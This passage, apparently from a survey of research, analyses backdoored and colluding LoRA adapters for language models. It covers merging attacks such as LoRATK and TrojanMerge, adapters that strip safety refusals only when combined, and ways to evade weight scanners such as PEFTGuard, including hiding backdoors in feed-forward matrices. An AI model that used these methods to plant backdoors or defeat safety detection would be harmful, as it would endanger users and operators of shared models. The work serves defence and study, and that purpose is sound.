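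The cross terms also depend on how each file splits its update into $B$ and $A$. For example, two rank-1 adapters might have $B_1 = (1,0)^{\top}$, $A_1 = (1,0)$, $B_2 = (0,1)^{\top}$ and $A_2 = (0,1)$. Adding their updates gives two singular values of 1, while adding their factors before multiplying gives one nonzero singular value of 2. Multiplying $B_1$ by 10 and dividing $A_1$ by 10 doesn't change the first adapter's behavior, but it raises the singular value from adding the factors to 10.1.

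The third method adds the update to the base model's weights and publishes the result as a full model, so there is no adapter file to scan. Subtracting the base model's weights recovers $\Delta W$, but rounding leaves thousands of tiny extra singular values, which a scanner designed for rank-16 updates has to discard first.

Merging can hide a backdoor from a scanner that relies on singular values. Suppose a backdoored update has singular values (8, 1, 1, 0), so the largest is 80% of the total. Adding a task update with values (5, 5, 5, 5) in perpendicular directions gives 8, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. The largest is now only 27% of the total, about what a harmless update might have. The higher rank also allows more entropy, which a spectral detector treats as a sign that an adapter is benign. Measures of strength tend to make a merged adapter look more suspicious, because adding unrelated updates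 increases the norm. A threshold set on unmerged adapters could therefore miss a merged backdoor or flag a harmless merge, depending on the statistic. PEFTGuard can at least process a merged adapter of any rank.

### One backdoor adapter for many tasks

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained backdoor adapters that change only the feed-forward matrices, then merged them with adapters for other tasks without further training. It is the published version of the 2024 paper *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, the source of the product-placement backdoor. The 2024 version merged adapters by adding their factors, while the published version avoids cross terms by adding their updates.

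The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The task adapters were for commonsense reasoning (eight tests), medical exam questions (MedQA) and programming (MBPP), and they changed five different sets of projections. The backdoors used the same three trigger phrases as the LoRAScan tests and made the model comply with harmful requests, make hostile remarks or refuse ordinary requests. The task and backdoor adapters usually both had full weight in the Llama merges, but for Mistral the backdoor adapter had 1.5 or 2 times the weight of the task adapter.

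The table gives averages over the three backdoors and the five sets of projections. Each triggered prompt for Llama contained one of the three phrases, while each one for Mistral contained all three.

| Model and task | Task score before merging | After | Backdoor success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, commonsense | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama, medical | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama, programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
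| Mistral, commonsense | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral, medical | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral, programming | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

Merging lowered task scores only slightly on Llama, except in programming. Most of the drop in commonsense came from task adapters that change only the query and key projections, an uncommon choice. For the other four sets of projections, the commonsense score fell by one percentage point or less. On Mistral, the programming adapter lost over 40% of its score after the merge, which might deter users.

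The compliance backdoor inflates the averages if the model already answers many harmful requests, because those answers count as successes even without a backdoor. The other two backdoors are better evidence of survival, since a normal model rarely insults its user or refuses an ordinary request. On Llama with the commonsense adapters, they worked 94% and 95% of the time after merging, which is strong evidence that they survived.

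The evidence is weaker for Mistral when the task adapter also changes the feed-forward matrices, because the average success rate on the commonsense adapters was then only 34%. That is roughly the average if the compliance backdoor always worked and the other two never did. But Mistral-7B complied with most harmful requests in the BackdoorLLM tests even without a backdoor, so the merge may have destroyed all three backdoors.

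Liu and colleagues also merged backdoors into adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the backdoors worked about 97% of the time. In a role-playing test on Llama, the merge lowered the task score only from 26.8 to 26.2, and the backdoors worked 96% of the time. The researchers ran each experiment once and trained the task adapters themselves, so the tests don't cover the unusual ranks and scales of adapters on a hub.

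The attack matters because an attacker can train one backdoor adapter and merge it with many public ones, without retraining for each task. Each merged adapter still performs the task its public adapter was built for, which gives people a reason to use it.

### The blind spot of attention-only scanners

The merge is particularly hard to detect when the task adapter changes only attention projections. The two adapters then have no matrices in common, so merging at full weight leaves the task adapter's attention updates unchanged and puts the entire backdoor in the feed-forward updates.

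Z-PEFT, the one-layer detector and the standard version of PEFTGuard read only attention projections, which are the same in the infected adapter and the harmless one. Each detector would therefore give both adapters the same score, and training it on more adapters wouldn't help. If such a detector flags 1% of the harmless task adapters, it will also flag 1% of their infected copies.

This result follows from the algebra and doesn't depend on how well the detectors work on other adapters. It also applies when the task adapter changes the feed-forward matrices, because the merge still leaves its attention updates unchanged. Such adapters are common. According to Liu and colleagues, about 70% of the LoRAs shared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 2025 changed all the attention and feed-forward projections.

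Deleting matrices from a backdoored adapter gives further evidence that feed-forward updates can carry the whole backdoor. In one test, a Llama model with an adapter that changed every projection produced hostile remarks on 100% of triggered prompts. Deleting the adapter's feed-forward matrices reduced this to 0%, while deleting its matrices for any one attention projection had no effect.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues got less clear-cut results with a backdoor that made a Llama-2 adapter write negatively about Joe Biden. On a 0 to 100 scale of how positive the answers were, a clean adapter scored 76 and the backdoored one scored 32. Deleting the backdoored adapter's feed-forward matrices raised its score to 69, but deleting only the value projection raised it to 63, and deleting only the output projection raised it to 59. A backdoor can therefore also depend on attention if the attacker trains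 every projection. An attacker can avoid this dependence by training only the feed-forward matrices.

A defender could look for adapters that change an unusual combination of projections. Merging a common type of task adapter with a feed-forward backdoor produces an adapter that changes the query, value and feed-forward matrices but not the key and output matrices. Very few benign adapters have this combination, so Liu and colleagues expected the check to produce few false alarms. They also showed that an attacker can evade it by taking the missing projections from a second backdoor adapter, which gives the merged file the most common combination. On Llama, this changed task scores and backdoor success rates by at most one percentage point.

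The evasion doesn't alter the projections that the task adapter changes. If the task adapter changes both query and value, a scanner that reads only those two still can't find any trace of the backdoor. A scanner that also reads key and output would read some of the second backdoor adapter's weights, but nobody has tested whether that is enough to detect the backdoor.

The obvious remedy is to scan the feed-forward matrices as well. For PEFTGuard, these updates would take up about 16 GiB per Llama-2-7B adapter, four times as much as the query and value updates. Spectral statistics would take up much less space, and Lelle's norm measurements suggest that there may be something to detect. Either approach would need a new training set, because PADBench doesn't cover these matrices.

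A hub could also check for copied feed-forward updates, though this check is untested. An attacker who reuses one backdoor adapter may upload many files with identical feed-forward updates, each with attention updates copied from a different public adapter. Comparing the products $BA$, or their canonical forms, would expose the copies even if the attacker had changed $B$ and $A$ while keeping their product the same. Honest remixes would match too, so a match would only be a reason to look closer. Small changes to the weights would defeat an exact comparison.

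### A replication on two smaller models

In their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues repeated the attack on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task adapter changed only attention, and the backdoor adapter changed only the feed-forward block. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. They measured how many of 99 such requests each model refused, and tested ordinary performance on 3,270 yes-or-no questions.

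| Model and trigger | Refusals before merging | Refusals after | Task accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, three phrases together | 99.0% | 9.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| Qwen, one phrase at a time | 98.0% | 10.1% | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama, three phrases together | 2.0% | 5.1% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| Llama, one phrase at a time | 0% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 72.1% |

The Qwen result supports LoRATK, since the merge turned a model that refused nearly everything into one that refused very little, while accuracy fell by about one point. The Llama result, a reported success rate of 95% to 96%, provides almost no evidence about the attack, because the model complied with nearly every request before the merge and refused slightly more afterward. Li and colleagues also point out the missing safety baseline.

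Even for Qwen, the trigger may not have caused the drop. The survey doesn't report how often the merged model refused the same requests without the trigger, so the merge may have weakened refusals in general. This is plausible because, in another of the survey's experiments, training the whole Qwen model further on ten harmless questions and answers cut its refusal rate from 100% to 22%. A general loss of refusals would still be dangerous, but it would be safety alignment drift rather than a backdoor.

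The replication also departs from the original method. Li and colleagues trained the backdoor adapter on commonsense questions before adding the backdoor, and the task adapter was trained on the same dataset. The shared dataset makes it less surprising that accuracy held up, and the result is little evidence of what happens when merging with an adapter for an unrelated task.

### What weakens a backdoor

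Several settings reduced the success of a backdoor after merging:

- **Overlapping projections.** When both the backdoor and task adapters changed only query and value on Llama, the hostile-remark backdoor worked 11% of the time and the refusal backdoor 14.5%. With a feed-forward backdoor adapter, these rates were 93.5% and 96%.
- **Lower weights.** In one comparison on Llama, halving the weight of both adapters cut the average success of feed-forward backdoors from 91% to 67%. The task score rose slightly, from 84.9% to 86.7%.
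- **A fixed response.** Backdoors that always produced the same sentence survived much less often than those with varied responses. A defender who tests merging only on fixed-response backdoors could wrongly conclude that it removes them.
- **Another task adapter.** In the 2024 experiments, merging a backdoored mathematics adapter with a clean coding adapter reduced product placement from 92.5% to 80%. When the coding adapter had the backdoor, merging reduced it from 85% to 55%. These merges added the factors, so cross terms may have contributed.

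Merging is still not a reliable defence. Liu and colleagues merged infected Llama adapters with a "safety LoRA", an adapter trained to make a model's answers safer, giving the safety LoRA 40% of the weight. The backdoor's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 90.6% with a medical adapter, and to 98.5% with a programming adapter.

A defensive adapter trained for a specific trigger might do better. In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues trained one on harmless answers to questions that contained the trigger. Merging it with the infected adapter cut product placement from 92.5% to 75%, and doubling the training data reduced it further but did not eliminate it. The defender must already know the trigger to use this method.

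### When the user does the merging

BadMerging is an attack on users who unknowingly merge a malicious model with several harmless ones. The attacker doesn't know which other models the user will choose or how the user will combine them. Simple averaging of six models multiplies each one's change to the weights by 1/6, so the backdoor has to work at that reduced scale.

*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested BadMerging on image classifiers, merging one malicious model with five harmless ones for other datasets. When the attacker trained all of the malicious model's weights, the backdoor worked on about 98% of triggered images after merging. When the attacker used LoRA, it worked on 47% to 59% of triggered images from the attacker's own dataset and 30% to 42% of those from another merged model's dataset. The backdoor worked more often at higher ranks. LoRA moved the weights a total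 distance of only 4 to 9 from the original model, compared with 129 to 172 for full training, which suggests that the smaller change was too weak to survive dilution by the other models.

LoBAM compensates for the dilution by amplifying the difference between a malicious and a benign version of the model, both of which the attacker trains with LoRA. Subtracting the benign version removes much of what both versions learned about the ordinary task, so the difference is a kind of backdoor vector. In one set of tests, LoBAM worked on over 98% of triggered images, compared with at most 57% for the next best attack.

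The amplification might help a defender detect the attack. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that too much of it moves the model far from a benign one and makes detection easier, so they limit it, and they report that LoBAM is hard to detect within that limit. Their experiments used vision models uploaded as full models, so they do not show how well amplification would work for a language-model adapter or how easily an adapter scanner would detect it.

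### Scanner tests on merged adapters

*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2026, describes the attack that combines poisoned and clean adapters and aims to control false triggering. The attack doesn't need the original training data. According to Li and colleagues, the paper's results show that this kind of merging can make PEFTGuard ineffective, because the signs of the backdoor become hard to separate from the rest of the weights. The survey gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how completely PEFTGuard failed or whether retraining it on merged adapters would help.

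Fewer false triggers would also make behavioural probes such as Lelle's less useful. Liu and colleagues found that incomplete triggers set off the hostile-remark backdoor in merged Llama adapters 4.2% of the time and the refusal backdoor 3.6%. A defender who guessed only part of a trigger would usually see normal behaviour.

The LoRATK paper also compares Llama's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, with clean and infected adapters. The average was 7.88 with clean adapters and 8.16 with infected ones. The paper considers this difference too small to identify a single infected adapter without many false alarms.

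Nobody appears to have published a test of a weight-reading scanner on adapters merged with the LoRATK method. LoRAScan and the behavioural probes do not depend on which projections contain the backdoor, so they might still work, but they also seem to be untested on these adapters. A user who plans to merge adapters should at least scan each one before its update is combined with the others. This can help only if one of the adapters already contains the backdoor, so it would miss adapters that are harmful only when merged.

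## Colluding LoRA: adapters that are harmful only together

Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, built adapters that leave a model's refusals intact when used one at a time. Once a user merges them, the model answers harmful requests that are worded normally and contain no trigger phrase. The likely victim is someone who runs a public chatbot and adds two useful-looking adapters to it. A scanner that examines each file separately can classify both correctly and still fail to protect this person.

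### Two correct scans and a harmful sum

Suppose a model stops refusing harmful requests once its adapters weaken its refusals by a total of 1.0 on some scale, and two adapters each weaken them by 0.6. A scanner tests each adapter separately, finds that the model still refuses, and passes both adapters. Both verdicts are correct, but a user who adds the two updates together weakens the refusals by 1.2, and the model complies.

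A stricter limit of 0.5 would catch this pair, but three adapters at 0.4 each would pass and still add up to 1.2. To protect people who merge up to five adapters, the limit would have to be below 0.2. Many harmless adapters would then fail, because ordinary fine-tuning often weakens refusals a little. Whether the original pair is safe also depends on the weights each user merges it with, since at half strength it adds up to only 0.6.

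Real adapters can be harder to catch than the ones in this example. The weight updates add up exactly, but the model's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to them. Each of Ding's two adapters for Llama 3, on its own, made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmful requests, so both would pass even a very strict limit on how much an adapter may weaken refusals.

### Whether "backdoor" is the right word

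*Backdoor Vectors* (2025), a study of merging attacks, follows the usual definition of a backdoor, which requires a trigger. Ding's merged model doesn't fit this definition, because it has lost its safeguards and complies with harmful requests however the user words them. The term fits the set of adapters better, since their maker planted a behaviour designed to appear only when they are merged.

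Because the merged model needs no trigger, anyone who gives it a few ordinary harmful requests will notice the problem. For the same reason, LoRAScan would have no trigger phrase to detect.

*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, which produces models whose backdoor works only after someone merges them and only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger worked no more often than random guessing would before merging, and nearly 100% of the time afterward. The experiments covered image classifiers, small text classifiers and two language models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. Because the merged model still needs the trigger to misbehave, testing it with ordinary prompts would not reveal the backdoor.

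In their slides, Wang and colleagues compare older merging attacks to pouring sewage into beer, where one bad ingredient spoils the mixture, and their own to dropping Mentos into Coke, where the reaction needs both ingredients. *BADTV* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of the first kind, in which one component contains the whole backdoor, whether the user adds it to a model or subtracts it.

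### Refusals and usefulness, alone and merged

Ding made a pair of adapters for each of three chat models, one to imitate Shakespeare's style and one for school mathematics. Both have rank 32 and change all four attention projections. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model complied with, first on AdvBench and then on the more varied HarmBench, according to HarmBench's classifier.

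| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% / 3.1% | 0% / 4.6% | 0% / 1.5% | 80.4% / 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% / 11.5% | 0% / 10.5% | 0% / 4.0% | 91.1% / 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% / 5.6% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 1.6% | 83.9% / 60.5% |

The HarmBench results are more reliable than the AdvBench results, because Ding also used AdvBench requests to make the adapters. The AdvBench percentages are all multiples of 1/56, so the test set probably had only 56 requests. The effect is still far too large to be chance, and it appears in all three models.

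A second judge, Llama Guard 3, rated even more of the merged models' answers unsafe, 98% to 100% on AdvBench and 90% to 95% on HarmBench. It is generally stricter, since it also rated 25% to 32% of the base models' HarmBench answers unsafe.

The adapters also look useful, and a user who tried the merged model on normal work would have no reason to suspect it. The style adapter cut Llama 3's perplexity on text in Shakespeare's style from 15.91 to 5.64, and the other adapter cut its perplexity on mathematics problems from 3.49 to 2.03. The merged model kept most of both gains. Merging changed the base models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by less than one percentage point. No model refused more than 3.4% of harmless prompts, with or without adapters.

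Splitting the attack across more adapters made little difference. With three or four adapters, the merged Llama 3 model complied with about 65% of HarmBench requests, compared with 60.5% with two. The average compliance rate for single adapters fell from 1.3% to about 0.5%, but both rates are below the base model's 5.6%.

Ding also merged each Llama 3 adapter with an unrelated coding adapter to check whether any merge would have the same effect. The coding adapter, an ordinary one, raised compliance from 5.6% to 16.0% on its own. Compliance was 16.4% when it was merged with the style adapter and 4.3% when it was merged with the mathematics adapter. The collapse therefore requires the matching adapter, at least in this test. A test of one coding adapter on one model can't show how often an unrelated adapter would cause the effect by accident.

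The evidence on merging weights is more limited. Ding mapped how strongly Llama 3 favours refusals and harmful answers as each adapter's weight varies, and found a fairly broad region around full strength where refusals collapse. This suggests that small changes in the weights won't protect the user. But Ding gives no compliance rates for other weights, including the common choice of averaging two adapters, which halves the strength of each.

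The same map shows that each adapter alone left refusals about as likely as before but made the text of harmful answers noticeably more probable. A scanner that measured this probability, instead of checking whether the model complies, might be able to flag a single adapter. Ding didn't test such a scanner, and benign adapters might cause a similar shift.

### Scanner results for single adapters

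Ding ran two weight-based checks on the Llama 3 adapters. In one, PEFTGuard, trained on its official data, classified every adapter as benign. This is weak evidence about weight scanners in general, because PADBench contains nothing like these adapters and PEFTGuard often missed even conventional backdoors that were absent from its training data. Ding reports only the verdicts, so the scores might still have ranked the colluding adapters above ordinary ones.

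The other check was SafeLoRA, a defence that compares an adapter's update with the difference between a safety-trained model and the same model without that training. A benign adapter scored highest and a harmful one lowest. The colluding adapters mostly fell between them, and the scores were too close to separate the groups.

Ding applied neither check to the merged update. PEFTGuard could process it, but a classifier trained on conventional backdoors may not flag it. Wang and colleagues found that existing detectors failed on the separate models, and they recommend checking the merged model as the defence against their attack.

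Llama Guard 3 may be a more promising defence than either weight scanner, although Ding used it only to score the attack. An operator could run it on every answer and block those it rates unsafe. On Ding's figures, this would have stopped most of the harmful answers. It would be less effective against merged adapters that secretly advertise a product or send data somewhere, because their answers can look harmless.

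### The same effect in full models

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe TrojanMerge, a similar attack on full models instead of adapters. They modified two models from each of three families and merged each pair. The table gives the share of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests that produced a harmful answer.

| Family | Originals alone | Originals merged | Modified models alone | Modified models merged |
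|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1%, 8.1% | 1.9% | 26.3%, 29.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0%, 1.9% | 3.1% | 23.3%, 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mistral | 25.0%, 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.1%, 26.2% | 85.4% |

The results after merging confirm the danger, but the attack is easier to detect than Ding's. In three of the six modified models, the rate of harmful answers rose by more than 20 percentage points, which an ordinary safety test would catch. The paper nevertheless describes the modified models as about as safe as the originals. The modified Mistral models also scored 14 to 16 points lower on MMLU.

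TrojanMerge reports figures on merging weights, which Ding's study lacks. With the combined change at 40% strength, the merged Llama 3 model gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests, compared with 81% at full strength. When one Mistral model received 90% of the weight, the rate fell from 85% to 47%. The attack worked with four merging methods, with average rates of harmful answers between 74% and 79%. Unless they stated otherwise, however, Li and colleagues used the settings that produced the most harmful answers, so the effect might be weaker for a user with different settings.

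Li and colleagues also tried a defence that chooses the merging weights with safety in mind. It gave nearly all the weight to one of the two models. They count this as a failure because the user doesn't get a balanced merge. For safety, though, this is close to refusing to merge, which is the right decision here.

### The number of combinations

A hub that wants to rule out collusion has to test combinations. For 10,000 adapters, the number of pairs is

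$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000.$$

The next table assumes, for illustration, that one safety test takes a minute on one graphics card. In the third row, each adapter in a pair can have one of three strengths, which gives nine settings per pair.

| What the hub tests | Tests | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| Each adapter alone | 10,000 | 7 days |
| Every pair | 49,995,000 | 95 years |
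| Every pair at nine settings | 449,955,000 | 856 years |
| Every group of three | about 167 billion | about 317,000 years |

Ding calls exhaustive scanning intractable, which is true if the scan must cover groups of every size, because the number of groups doubles with each new adapter. Scanning every pair among 10,000 adapters is possible but expensive, taking 1,000 GPUs about five weeks. A test that wrongly flags one harmless pair in 1,000 would also raise about 50,000 false alarms, and each new upload would add 10,000 pairs to scan. An attacker can avoid a pairwise scan by using groups of three, which Ding found to work as well as pairs.

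The real number of pairs is smaller, because adapters normally work together only if they share a base model. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* used Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct because it had the most public LoRAs at the time. The paper kept 958 of them, which form 458,403 pairs, and one card could test those in under 11 months. But users can choose from more than these 958, because the paper excluded some adapters for reasons such as missing licence information.

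The problem nearly disappears for an organisation with its own short list of approved adapters. Ten adapters form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and one GPU could test all of them at full strength in about 17 hours if each test took a minute.

### Testing fewer combinations

The most direct way to avoid the hub's problem is to test the merged model the user is about to run. This takes one test per merge, however many adapters the hub has. Ding's results suggest that it would work well against this attack. Even the least compliant of the three merged models, Gemma, would answer about ten of 20 HarmBench requests, while its base model would answer fewer than one on average. Against MergeBackdoor, the tester would again have to guess a trigger.

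A hub could instead test the combinations that adapter authors recommend in their model cards. Ding suggests that an attacker might use a model card to persuade people to install both parts, and a hub can read the same text. There is no evidence yet of how many attacks this would catch. Testing only popular combinations looks less useful, because there seems to be no published list of which language-model adapters people combine, and a new malicious pair wouldn't be on such a list anyway.

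Comparing only adapters by the same author also takes little compute. If 2,000 authors had five adapters each, only 20,000 pairs would share an author, or 0.04% of all pairs. Such pairs occur in practice. Two of the four adapters that *Audit Before You Merge* combined on Llama 3.1, one for code and one for medicine, came from the same uploader. An attacker can evade this check by opening a second account, and no study has measured how well the check works.

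Re-running safety tests after every merge is more thorough than testing once at the end, because it shows which addition caused a problem. *Audit Before You Merge* demonstrates this routine with capability tests. The mathematics score fell from 70.7% to 68.5%, 65.1%, 62.9% and then 61.5% as four adapters were added at full strength. Capability tests would not have caught Ding's pairs, which left MMLU scores almost unchanged, and *Audit Before You Merge* warns that its checks do not detect backdoors or jailbreaks. The routine therefore also needs to test the model's responses to harmful requests. TrojanMerge is sensitive to the merging weights, which is a reason to repeat the tests whenever those weights change, even if the adapters stay the same.

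A very short test can miss a problem adapter. *Audit Before You Merge* compared adapted models with the base model on ten short prompts, and an adapter made for a different base model looked normal. Adding that adapter to the four others cut the mathematics score from 61.5% to 38.1%.

### The chance that a user installs both parts

Nobody appears to have measured how often people combine language-model adapters from unknown authors. Some merging methods pick adapters at random, and one that picked 20 of the 958 LoRAs for Llama 3.1 would include both adapters in a given pair about once in 2,400 attempts. Other methods pick the adapters that score best on the user's task, so an attacker could improve these odds by making both adapters good at the same task.

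Users may also have little reason to combine strangers' adapters for better results. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* found limited benefit over training a new LoRA on the same data, and merging LoRAs filled with random numbers worked about as well as merging real ones. People who want two distinct skills, such as mathematics and a writing style, have a better reason to install two adapters, and the adapters in Ding's pairs offer distinct skills.

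If one in ten users who install one adapter in a colluding set also install the next, a two-part attack reaches 10% of those who install the first adapter, and a three-part attack reaches 1%. A conventional backdoored adapter, including one made with LoRATK, needs only one installation. Since hubs don't appear to scan individual adapters for backdoors, most attackers would gain little from splitting the attack. Collusion would become more attractive if hubs began to scan single adapters well.
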